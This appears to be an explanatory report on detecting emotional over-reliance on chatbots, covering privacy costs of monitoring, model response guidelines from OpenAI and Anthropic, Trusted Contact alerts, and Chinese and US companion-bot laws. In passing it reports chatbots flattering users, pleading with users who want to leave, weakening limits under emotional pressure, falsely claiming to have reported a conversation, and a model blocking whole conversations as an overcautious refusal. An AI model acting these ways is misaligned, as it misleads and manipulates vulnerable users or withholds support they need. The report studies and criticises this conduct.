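An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of users in a group that makes up 5% of all users, and 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate would be only about 0.15%, but that group would receive about a third of all false flags.

Differences in language and culture are likely causes of error. "My dear, what would I do without you" can be a declaration or a routine thank-you, depending on the place, and a literal translation can make it sound stronger. Annotators may also disagree about whether a 30-year-old who asks for approval before every family decision has lost confidence or is showing ordinary respect. OpenAI drew its clinicians from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries, which should help it notice such problems, but each of its published estimates is a single figure for all users. The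 donated chats came only from English-speaking adults, and Nguyen and colleagues say their results may not apply to other languages or populations.

Disability could cause both false alarms and missed cases. A man who cannot speak and uses a chatbot to prepare everything he wants to say would look extremely reliant, although the chatbot may be how he keeps in touch with his friends. An autistic woman who says that text is easier than talking might trigger a detector for social withdrawal, even though she is describing a lifelong preference. Someone who expresses distress in flat, factual language might never trigger a detector. These examples give reason to expect unequal error rates, but a developer would still have to measure them. That would require enough labelled conversations from each group and annotators who know what is ordinary in that group. The developer would also need to know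 who belongs to which group, which means collecting more sensitive data.

### People who say little

The 90% recall in the worked example is probably too high for over-reliance, because a developer can measure recall only on cases that someone has identified. If the student talks only about films, the detector won't flag them, and the test won't count them as a missed case.

Missed cases also compound from one stage to the next. Anthropic's first filter kept about 88% of the conversations that its larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If a second stage caught 90% of the conversations the filter kept, the two together would catch about 79%. If only half of over-reliant users ever wrote anything revealing, overall recall would be about 40%. The 90% and the one-half are assumptions, and the share of users who never reveal anything is the hardest to estimate.

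A live system can fail to report even acute danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the safeguards did not do what families expected. An alert can fail at any point between the detector and the parent's phone, so this is not a measure of the detector's recall. But a suicidal message is usually a much clearer signal than a possible sign of over-reliance, such as a user declining a third invitation in a month. Even for self-harm and violence, OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

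Lowering the detector's threshold would catch some quieter users, but only those who show some sign of over-reliance, and it would cause more false alarms among people who talk openly about their feelings. Such a detector will tend to flag expressive people most often, and they are not necessarily the people in most trouble.

### What monitoring collects, and who sees it

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Looking for distress means analysing far more private material. The donated companion chats covered mental health, sexuality, loneliness and family conflict, and included details about partners and relatives who had not agreed to take part.

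Monitoring can also create a record that labels a user as lonely, with dates and a severity rating, even if they have never described themselves that way. OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations in multiple languages, quote evidence of a problem and explain its perceived effect on the user, sometimes inferring that effect from a slight change of tone. These judges look for faults in the model's behaviour, but the same technique could be used to track a user's moods. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company might keep such signals as permanent profiles, or use them to personalise the product and increase engagement.

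OpenAI says trained reviewers examine some of the chats its systems flag, and that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations.

People also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to show that people read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that some messages contain sensitive personal information. The readers include hundreds of outside contractors. OpenAI anonymises the conversations first but acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Removing a name does little to protect someone who has described their village,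 their illness and their stepfather's job. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that under a 2025 ruling by the European Union's top court, the company that collects the data is responsible for telling users.

Each false alarm that reaches a reviewer adds to the loss of privacy by exposing the chats of someone who did not need help. With 900 million weekly users, 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector for attachment would produce about 2.1 million flags a week, of which about 900,000 would be false alarms. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 4,400 full-time reviewers. The actual capacity appears to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.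 Sarah, one of the group's readers, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Knowing that conversations are monitored might stop people from confiding in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she had expected a stranger to read the conversation, she might have told no one. Yet because it stayed private, nobody who could have helped her learned of it before she died. Her case can be used to argue both for and against monitoring, and it cannot show how many people monitoring would deter from confiding. Any such effect would also reduce recall, probably most among people with particular reason to fear exposure, such as a teenager with a violent father.

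### What privacy protections can fix

Processing data locally, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the donated chats, means fewer organisations hold it. When a chatbot runs on a company's servers, though, the company has the text even if the detector runs on the user's phone. Running the detector on the phone could keep its record of the user's moods from the company, but a controlling partner who picked up the phone might find it.

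Aggregation, as in Anthropic's pipeline, keeps researchers from reading anyone's chats, but software still has to process every conversation. Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single transcripts, so they could not follow a user over months.

Deleting records quickly limits what can leak, what a court can demand and what a marketing team can reuse, but it removes the history needed to detect dependence that develops slowly. A company could keep only a few numbers, such as how many late nights a user spent on the app each week, and delete the text. This would be less revealing than a transcript, though a year of those numbers would still be fairly intimate.

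Letting users request the check would do more for both privacy and accuracy. Some probably would, since a fifth of the companion users in the Elon survey had already asked an AI about their own use. If 10% of those who asked for a review of their past chats were over-reliant, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have 91% precision, compared with 12% when it screens everyone. The 10% is a guess, and the student might never ask. But users who did ask would know what the software was reading and could delete the result.

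## Ways a model can push back, and the rules developers give it

If a detector flags the student, or the student asks whether these late nights are healthy, the right reply depends on what the chatbot would be questioning. This could be a belief ("everyone is against me"), a plan ("I'm dropping my friends") or the student's bond with the chatbot ("you are all I need").

### Beliefs, plans and the bond

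A user's belief may be true, and the chatbot has usually heard only one side, so the most useful thing it can do is help the user check it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who thinks television newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges that the user has noticed a connection, mentions that coincidences can feel meaningful, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. It neither agrees nor tells the user they are ill. Similarly, if a user says "Everyone is against me," the chatbot can ask what happened and whether anyone behaved differently.

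The user should decide what to do, and the chatbot can help mainly by talking through the consequences. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user is considering cutting off all their friends because the friends never understand. In the approved reply, the chatbot accepts that a short break can be fine, warns that talking to nobody might make the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. When a different user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the chatbot in the approved reply gives no verdict and asks when the feelings began to change. The chatbot can reasonably be firmer about the friends because losing everyone at once is risky for almost anybody, whereas it has very little information about the boyfriend. But even a mild defence of family ties would be wrong for the man whose father used to hit him.

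The chatbot is one of the two parties to the bond, so it can change its own side without persuading the user of anything. In OpenAI's example, a user confesses romantic feelings for the chatbot and asks if that is okay. In the approved reply, the chatbot says that closeness is natural after many meaningful conversations, and that the feelings are fine if they don't affect the user's relationships or make the user withdraw. In the unacceptable reply, it says it returns the feelings and claims to see the user in a way other people never could.

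A sensible reply can still fail to address the user's problem. If someone thinks everyone is against them, telling them to call a friend assumes that the belief is false. When someone is about to leave a group chat, reminding them that they are talking to an AI doesn't address what is happening in the chat.

### From a question to a refusal

Replies differ in force, meaning how much they would burden a user who did not need them. More forceful replies need stronger evidence. The thresholds in this table are judgements.

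| Reply | What the student might read | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How have things been with your friends lately?" | One weak sign |
| Support with redirection | "That sounds lonely. Could you tell Maya some of this?" | Stated unhappiness, and someone who could plausibly help |
| Plain disagreement | "I don't think they've all turned on you. Maya invited you last week." | Facts from the user that contradict the claim |
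| Statement of what the model is | "I'm an AI, and I don't wait for you between chats." | A direct question, or a decision that rests on a mistake about the chatbot |
| Declining a role | "I can't be your only friend, but we can keep talking." | A request for exclusivity, or a long pattern of it |
| Refusal to continue | "I'm ending this conversation." | Almost never dependence alone |

A question is easy to ask, but it can be loaded ("Don't you think you should see your friends?"). It also keeps the conversation going, which is a problem if the concern is that the student talks to the chatbot until two in the morning. A question can also be too weak. If the user in the newscaster example adds that the experience is stressful and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI marks the same gentle question down for ignoring the distress. The better reply suggests talking to a clinician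 or someone they trust.

Redirecting a user to other people fails when the user has nobody to turn to, or when the person most readily available is the problem. It also fails when it replaces support. OpenAI rejects a reply to a suicidal user that opens by saying the chatbot isn't a therapist and the user should find one, even though the reply then gives a crisis line. The approved reply also gives crisis numbers, but only after responding to what the user said.

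Anthropic has a further worry about automatic referrals, which it explains in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a description of how it wants Claude to think and behave. Training Claude to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, could teach Claude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. Anthropic thinks that lesson could then affect Claude's behaviour on quite different subjects.

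To disagree plainly, the model needs evidence about the point in dispute. Evidence of dependence isn't enough, because a badly over-reliant user can still be right about their friends. Contradicting the user after hearing only a small part of the story is the same mistake as calling a partner toxic after hearing about one quarrel.

A model can say in one sentence that it is an AI, and sometimes it needs to, for example when a user is staying up so that the chatbot won't be lonely. But this may change less than expected, because many people feel guilt or grief over a chatbot even though they know it is artificial. Repeating it tells them nothing new and can seem tactless. The statement also has to be accurate. OpenAI tells its models not to claim confidently that they are conscious or that they are not, so "I'm a program and I feel nothing" would go too far.

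A chatbot can decline to be someone's exclusive partner and still keep talking to them. If a user asks it to promise that they will never need anyone else, the request alone is enough evidence to justify refusing, and refusing doesn't affect the nurse because she would never ask. Declining is much harder when the role has developed over months with the model's cooperation, because the user will experience the change as a break-up. The model also has to distinguish being a user's exclusive partner from playing one in a story.

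Refusing to continue is the most forceful response and the hardest to justify. It takes away a confidant from someone who may have no one else to confide in, and it teaches them to hide the problem next time. OpenAI tells its models never to end a conversation about mental health or change the subject. Blocking whole conversations, as the supervising model did with those it classified as parasocial, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

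A narrower refusal often makes more sense. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. In the approved reply, the model offers no flights, mentions the lack of sleep, and suggests resting and talking the trip over with a professional or someone close. Askell and colleagues write that when Claude declines part of a task, it should say so, though it need not explain why, and should not quietly give a worse answer. By that standard, a chatbot should not make itself duller to drive away a user who seems too attached.

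### OpenAI's reply to a user who prefers AI to people

OpenAI's sample reply to a user who likes talking to AIs more than to real people combines several of these steps. The user's remark begins with "That's why", so it follows from something the sample leaves out. The chatbot may have just been patient about a mistake, or the user may have described a humiliating lunch. A good reply would differ a little between the two cases.

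The reply opens by thanking the user and saying the chatbot is glad they enjoy the conversations. This makes the user less likely to feel told off for an honest remark. But "glad" implies a feeling, and OpenAI has since instructed ChatGPT not to imply feelings when it talks to teenagers.

Next the chatbot sets a limit, saying that it is there to add to what people give the nurse, not to replace it. The reply declines a role without criticising her. However, she stated only a preference and never said that the chatbot had replaced anyone, so she might reasonably wonder why she was being corrected.

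The chatbot then says that people can surprise and challenge the user, and can show care in ways that words on a screen cannot. It adds that the user deserves such connection, which is kinder than saying they ought to seek it. But its reason for seeking people out is generic, and could sound hollow to someone whose recent surprises from other people were all unpleasant. In the same passage, the chatbot offers to be available at any time, which may be why the user finds it easier than people.

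The sample reply ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier or better. "You're awake at 3 a.m." suggests a situation like the nurse's. "Nobody sighs when I stammer" suggests a problem that a speech therapist or kinder friends could help with, and "I've stopped bothering with anyone else" would be a reason for concern. Because the answer determines which reason for human contact is relevant, it may be better for the model to ask first and leave the middle of the reply for later. But some users will never answer, and the sample reply at least gives them the main point.

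The chatbot could also give the same advice as a lecture, telling the user that relying on AI for company is unhealthy, that real relationships matter, and that they should consider therapy. This reply would diagnose the user from one remark and leave them nothing to respond to except the accusation. Askell and colleagues list lecturing and unnecessary preachiness among the faults they want Claude to avoid.

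Plain agreement would be something like "People are exhausting, and I'm always here," and would probably be the most welcome of the three replies. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* quotes research led by Myra Cheng, published in *Science* in 2026, in which participants found sycophantic replies more trustworthy and were more likely to return for similar advice. They also became surer that they were right in a conflict and less likely to apologise. The experiment studied quarrels, not dependence on a chatbot, but someone who is less willing to make up with a friend has one more reason to turn to the chatbot for company.

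### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its rules on 27 October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The section has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither a user nor a company building on the model can override it. It requires the model to support "the user's connection to the wider world", even if the user sees the model as a companion. It forbids any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human contact. The model also must not start flirting or become unduly familiar. For example, it can tell a lonely user that it is there to talk, but not that it wishes it could hold them.

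OpenAI wants its models to be a "firm sounding board" and not to change their views just to agree with the user, but a developer or user can explicitly override this rule against flattery. A company could therefore build a companion on OpenAI's model that praises every poem a user writes, but not one that tells the user to forget about other people. In practice, flattery and isolation can be hard to separate, because constant praise may itself make other people seem disappointing.

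OpenAI wants the model to help users find their own way through life and not make decisions for them. Under a separate rule, the model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own and should support their explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". This rule is more workable if it lets the model openly give users reasons to keep their friends, but not withhold facts or manipulate users to persuade them. Read literally, it would rule out encouraging anyone to keep their friends.

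OpenAI sets stricter rules for ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December, and OpenAI revised them on 18 August 2026. Under the revision, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). These rules apply when users give their age as 13 to 17 or OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18, so they would also apply to an adult whom the system mistakes for a minor.

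The August revision also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A model that followed such a rule would not have told Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation. OpenAI's notes on the revision mention no change to the rule for adults on real-world ties.

In Anthropic's constitution, published on 21 January 2026, Askell and colleagues write that they do not want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that reliance, as when someone asks for a piece of code and has no wish to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

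This test works well in some cases. The housebound woman who chats every morning would probably endorse the habit after thinking it over, so Claude would have no reason to discourage her. The users who spent up to eight hours a day with Claude did not endorse their use, since they called it a problem themselves. The student's case is harder because Claude has to guess what they would think on reflection, and someone who is very attached may sincerely endorse the attachment now and regret it in a year.

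Askell and colleagues draw the rest of their guidance from what people generally recognise as good and bad influences. They count flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled. It should not tell even a white lie, so it could not reassure the student that the friends will surely understand. It can voice concerns about a decision in the user's own life but should respect the user's right to make it.

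The two companies therefore want similar behaviour but specify it differently. OpenAI pairs many of its rules with examples of good and bad replies, so an outsider can check a transcript against them fairly easily. Anthropic mostly gives reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. Askell and colleagues accept that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate, but think rules can produce poor results in situations nobody foresaw. Their case for judgement is fairly strong for emotional dependence, because the same sentence can come from a nurse or from a student in trouble. An outside auditor would still struggle to prove that Claude had judged badly.

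### How the rules reach the model's replies

To get a model to follow its principles, OpenAI first turns them into detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. For the October 2025 update, more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysing the models' answers, rating the safety of replies from different models or advising on the approach. OpenAI then trained the model further to follow the guides.

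Language models then grade the new model's replies, but they check only for content that OpenAI's policy disallows. A preachy lecture about the value of friendship might well pass, since it doesn't encourage attachment to ChatGPT. If the guides are wrong about what helps people, the training and the grading could both be wrong in the same way, and the score would not show it.

Anthropic gives the model a larger part in the process. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude critiques and revises its own answers during training using the constitution's principles, so that Anthropic does not rely only on human feedback. For instance, Claude might draft a reply telling the student that they don't need those friends, criticise the draft for fostering isolation, and write a better one to learn from.

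Neither method gives a company full control over how a model behaves. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by OpenAI's then head of model behaviour, describes a model's behaviour as a mix of deliberate design decisions and how those decisions generalise, in both intended and unintended ways. For example, a model that has learned to mention human connection when a user says "you're my best friend" may also mention it when a user says this to thank it for fixing a spreadsheet.

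A company can also change which model answers. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was sending the sensitive parts of some conversations to models that handled distress better. This can improve a reply without any new training, but the user may notice a change of voice in the middle of a difficult conversation.

### When to raise it

Most of OpenAI's examples have one message and one reply, so they give little guidance on when to raise a worry. In one example that does address timing, a user on a video call leaves food cooking on a lit stove and walks out of view. OpenAI counts a warning at this point as a violation. It wants the model to say nothing until black smoke appears, and then to speak up.

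Slow dependence rarely produces a sign as clear as smoke, but the example is still a good argument against pushing back at the first mention. A user who says once that AI is easier than people should get a friendly reply and perhaps a light question. After several similar remarks, the chatbot can point out the pattern: "That's the third invitation you've turned down this month." This is better than a general remark about human connection because the user can check it and explain any innocent reason for it.

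Waiting to push back also has risks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules.

Chatbots also seem to struggle when users express strong emotion. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested popular chatbots with simulated users based on 298 ethically sensitive dialogues. The simulated users began with a tentative account of a morally difficult situation, then moved through blame and direct challenges to weary detachment. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but they also repeated themselves, moralised rigidly or weakened their limits, and these failures became more likely as the emotion escalated. The results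 suggest that a chatbot should not save all its pushback for the most emotional moment, but because the simulated users were deliberately difficult, they do not show how often a lonely student would meet the same problems.

That is also a bad moment for the user. Someone who is crying at three in the morning cannot easily weigh a comment about their habits, and their trust in the chatbot may be what keeps them talking. The chatbot should deal with safety and comfort first, and can suggest a person who might help that night without mentioning dependence. The next day is a better time to discuss how much the user relies on it. But that discussion may never happen if the user opens a new chat about coursework and the model has no record of the night before.

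### Ten messages from one student

Suppose the student is 19 and keeps one chat open from late September, so the model can see every earlier message. In the first message, the student asks for a film to watch on Friday and mentions skipping a party that sounded tiring. The model should recommend a film. In the second, a week later, the student says they turned down another invitation and that talking here is easier. This is one weak sign of over-reliance, and the model can ask what makes it easier. In the third, the student says two essays are due and they have no energy left for people. The model should accept this explanation, help with the essays and not bring up friends.

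By the fourth message, the deadline has passed and the essays are finished, but the student has just said no to Maya's birthday dinner. The earlier explanation no longer covers this, so the model can point that out and ask how things are with the group. In the fifth message, the student says that everyone is against them. The model should say that this sounds painful and ask what happened. In the sixth, the student explains that two friends went to a concert without them. Now that the model has a specific event to discuss, it can acknowledge that being left out hurts but disagree that everyone is against them, since Maya wanted them at her birthday.

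In the seventh message, sent at three in the morning, the student says they are crying, have not slept and cannot face anybody. The model should stop discussing whether the friends are hostile and ask directly whether the student is thinking of hurting themselves. If the student says yes, it should give a crisis line and encourage them to contact someone immediately. Here the student says no, so the model can help them calm down and suggest waking their flatmate or ringing their sister in the morning.

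By the next afternoon the student feels better. In the eighth message, they thank the model, tell it "you are all I need" and say they are leaving the group chat. The evidence is now much stronger than it was in September, and the student is calm enough to discuss it. The model can be warm about the night before and still say that it can't be the only one they talk to. It can also suggest muting the group chat, which is easier to undo than leaving. In the ninth message, the student asks whether the model would miss them. The model should answer only that it is an AI and does not wait for them between messages.

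In the tenth message, the student is irritated. They write that the model keeps going on about their friends and that they would like to talk about a film. The complaint is fair because the model has raised the subject in most of its recent replies, and the student has understood the concern. The model should tell them that the decision is theirs and then talk about the film. If they mention a week later that they have stopped going to lectures, the model has a new reason to ask.

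## Reminders, human review and alerts, and the laws that require them

The replies to the student depend on the model choosing the right words each time. A developer can also add measures that don't depend on wording, such as showing a pop-up after two hours, switching to another model or texting the student's sister. Lawmakers have mostly regulated measures like these, perhaps because an inspector can more easily check whether a pop-up appeared than whether a reply was tactful.

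### Measures around the conversation

Companies and lawmakers often combine two kinds of reminder that address different problems. A break prompt suggests that someone who has been using a chatbot for a long time stop for a while, and an identity notice tells users that they are talking to software, in case they believe otherwise. ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

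Both can use a timer, so they need no classifier and nobody has to read the conversation. But a timer is a crude way to detect over-reliance. It would flag the student, who spends four hours a night in the chat, but also a programmer working through a difficult bug. It would miss someone who opens the app for two minutes thirty times a day, although frequent use may be a better sign of dependence than long sessions.

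OpenAI has rerouted sensitive parts of some ChatGPT conversations to a different model. Rerouting makes sense in a crisis, because a safer model can answer the next message and a false alarm does little harm. But when dependence develops slowly, there is no obvious message at which to switch. A user who is attached to the first model's manner may also experience the switch as a loss.

A service could also end the chat, but like a model's refusal to continue, that would take support away from an over-reliant user. Making it easy for the user to leave is much safer. Some chatbots make leaving harder with pleas for one more message, which several of the laws discussed below forbid.

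OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it detects signs of acute distress. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that trained reviewers as well as automated systems may trigger these alerts. Parents would not learn from an alert about acute distress that their teenager's use has tripled since the summer, which is closer to what Megan Garcia's lawyers said an adult should have known about her son.

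### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering alerts for adult users through an optional ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact. In settings, a user nominates one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. The feature turns on only if that person accepts within a week of receiving an invitation that explains the role.

Automated systems then flag conversations in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. When this happens, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to start that conversation.

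Next, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI tries to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, encourages the contact to check in, and links to advice on handling sensitive conversations. It doesn't include chat details or a transcript. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

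Telling the user first lets them call their friend and explain in their own words. Human review should stop many false alarms before they reach the friend, although the user will already have seen the warning. The feature cannot help people who have nobody to nominate, some of whom are probably among the most isolated users.

Trusted Contact sends alerts for self-harm but not for dependence, so the student could turn down every invitation from September to December without setting one off. This limit is reasonable because evidence of dependence is usually weaker, the need is less urgent, and a mistaken alert would still tell a friend something private. Letting users choose their own trigger would reduce these problems, but Trusted Contact doesn't offer that option. In September, for example, the student might ask the service to tell their sister if they start spending more than three hours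 a night in the app. The service would need only to track the student's time and have their consent.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China regulates dependence much more directly. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services, which took effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

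The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if these involve no sustained emotional interaction. These details come from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

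Article 8 forbids providers from pandering excessively to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction that harms their real relationships. Under Article 10, a service may not have the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, and its provider must be able to warn users about over-dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.

It is unclear whether a regulator applying Article 8 would have to show that a relationship was damaged. Just Security treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists pandering, dependence and damaged relationships together, as if all three were necessary. If they are, the ban will be hard to enforce, because chat logs rarely show what happened to a user's friendships.

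Article 18 requires providers to tell all users that they are dealing with AI. If a provider finds that a user is tending towards over-dependence or addiction, it must also remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up, that AI generated the content. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch the time, whether or not they show signs of dependence. Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

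The rules on danger resemble Trusted Contact but give the user less choice. Providers must require users to register and supply information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in mortal danger, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact. The Measures require providers to protect privacy but do not require human review before an alert or specify what the alert may contain.

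Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other service that the Measures cover. Providers must build a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. With the summary, a guardian could notice rising use long before there is an emergency.

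### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft had gone further. It appeared in December 2025 in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), and its main differences from the final text were these:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing users | Assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction | Identify safety risks to users, and respond to extreme emotion or danger |
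| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Explicit suicidal intent | Have a person take over the conversation, and reach a guardian or emergency contact | Provide help, and reach a guardian or emergency contact |
| Serious safety risk | If a user is at risk, restrict or end that user's service and report it to the authorities | If the service poses the risk, restrict or suspend it |
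| Minors | Companionship services with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and prominent risk warnings |

The first change matters most for dependence. The draft required providers to assess how dependent users were, while the final text requires a pop-up when a provider finds signs of over-dependence. The final text still implies detection, because providers must also be able to warn of over-dependence and can hardly do that without some way to detect it. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the pop-up requirement by not looking for signs. But the text gives no method or standard of accuracy, and it no longer requires providers to assess users' emotions, which may spare users some intrusive monitoring.

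*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina newsletter, 2026) concludes that the government removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Human takeover is a clear example, since companies would have needed staff who could step into any conversation at any hour. Dropping the duty to restrict or end service for at-risk users also seems wise, because the duty could have cut them off from the chatbot when they were most distressed.

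Companies must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when they launch a service, change it significantly, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Just Security notes that the assessment covers how long people use the service but does not score dependence separately. Fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when someone's life or health is harmed, which are trivial sums for a large technology company. But regulators can also order a service to stop, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

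### The companies that withdrew their personas

The companies behind China's largest AI apps responded by removing features. Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its user-built personas on 30 June 2026, according to Just Security. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Alibaba's Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July, and that ByteDance's Doubao would also take its agents offline on 15 July. Doubao's stated reason was "product function adjustments", with no mention of the new rules. The agents included tutors and task assistants as well as companions, so the companies removed more than the rules appear to require.

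Doubao and Qwen gave users less than two weeks' notice. Qwen said users would lose access to earlier conversations, and Doubao said its data would no longer be viewable or recoverable in the app after 15 October. On the social platform Rednote, some people mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners, while some parents of young children were relieved. The Measures require advance notice of a shutdown where possible, but set no minimum period and do not require help for users attached to the service.

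ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Just Security cites a *Beijing Daily* investigation that found Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four personas: three teachers and a homework helper. But in Maoxiang's privacy policy, the company says only that it "may" verify ages, and a child can register with an adult's identity or phone number. The rules abruptly ended some people's attachments and may have moved other people to an app that specialises in such attachments.

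### What US states require

American states have focused on suicide and the protection of children. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the paper lists the other nine, including Connecticut's, as taking effect in 2027. But Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. That law, SB5, combines several separate AI bills, so its parts may take effect on different dates.

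The table compares five of the laws, drawing mainly on Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law | What operators must detect | Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Rules on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | At the start and every three hours | None specific |
| California SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | When a user could mistake it for a person; every three hours for known minors, with a break prompt | None specific |
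| Oregon SB 1546 | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | When a user could mistake it for a person; every three hours for minors, with a break prompt | Design limits for minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Design limits for minors |
| Connecticut SB5 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm or violence towards others | Every three hours; hourly for minors | Protections for minors |

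None of the five laws requires an operator to detect that a user is becoming dependent. The detection duties concern danger, and the usual response is a referral to a crisis line. Oregon requires a further intervention if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral, but as Gluck points out, the law does not define that intervention. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure will not measure dependence or whether the referrals helped.

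The laws mention dependence mostly in rules on how companies may design chatbots for minors. Oregon's law requires operators to prevent a companion from simulating emotional dependence on a young user, which means the chatbot may not pretend to need the child. A companion also may not act hurt or abandoned when a minor wants to leave, or use unpredictable rewards to maximise engagement. Washington's list of prohibited practices is longer and comes closer to addressing the user's own dependence. It includes excessive praise meant to create attachment, encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents, and output designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot.

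Washington's rule would probably prohibit a chatbot from telling a teenager to drop their friends. But the rule uses the word "designed", so it might not cover a chatbot that agrees ten times that a quiet night in sounds nice. No single reply promotes isolation, and the company may never have intended the pattern. Oregon's limits may also face a First Amendment challenge, since Gluck notes that restricting what chatbots say may raise free-speech questions.

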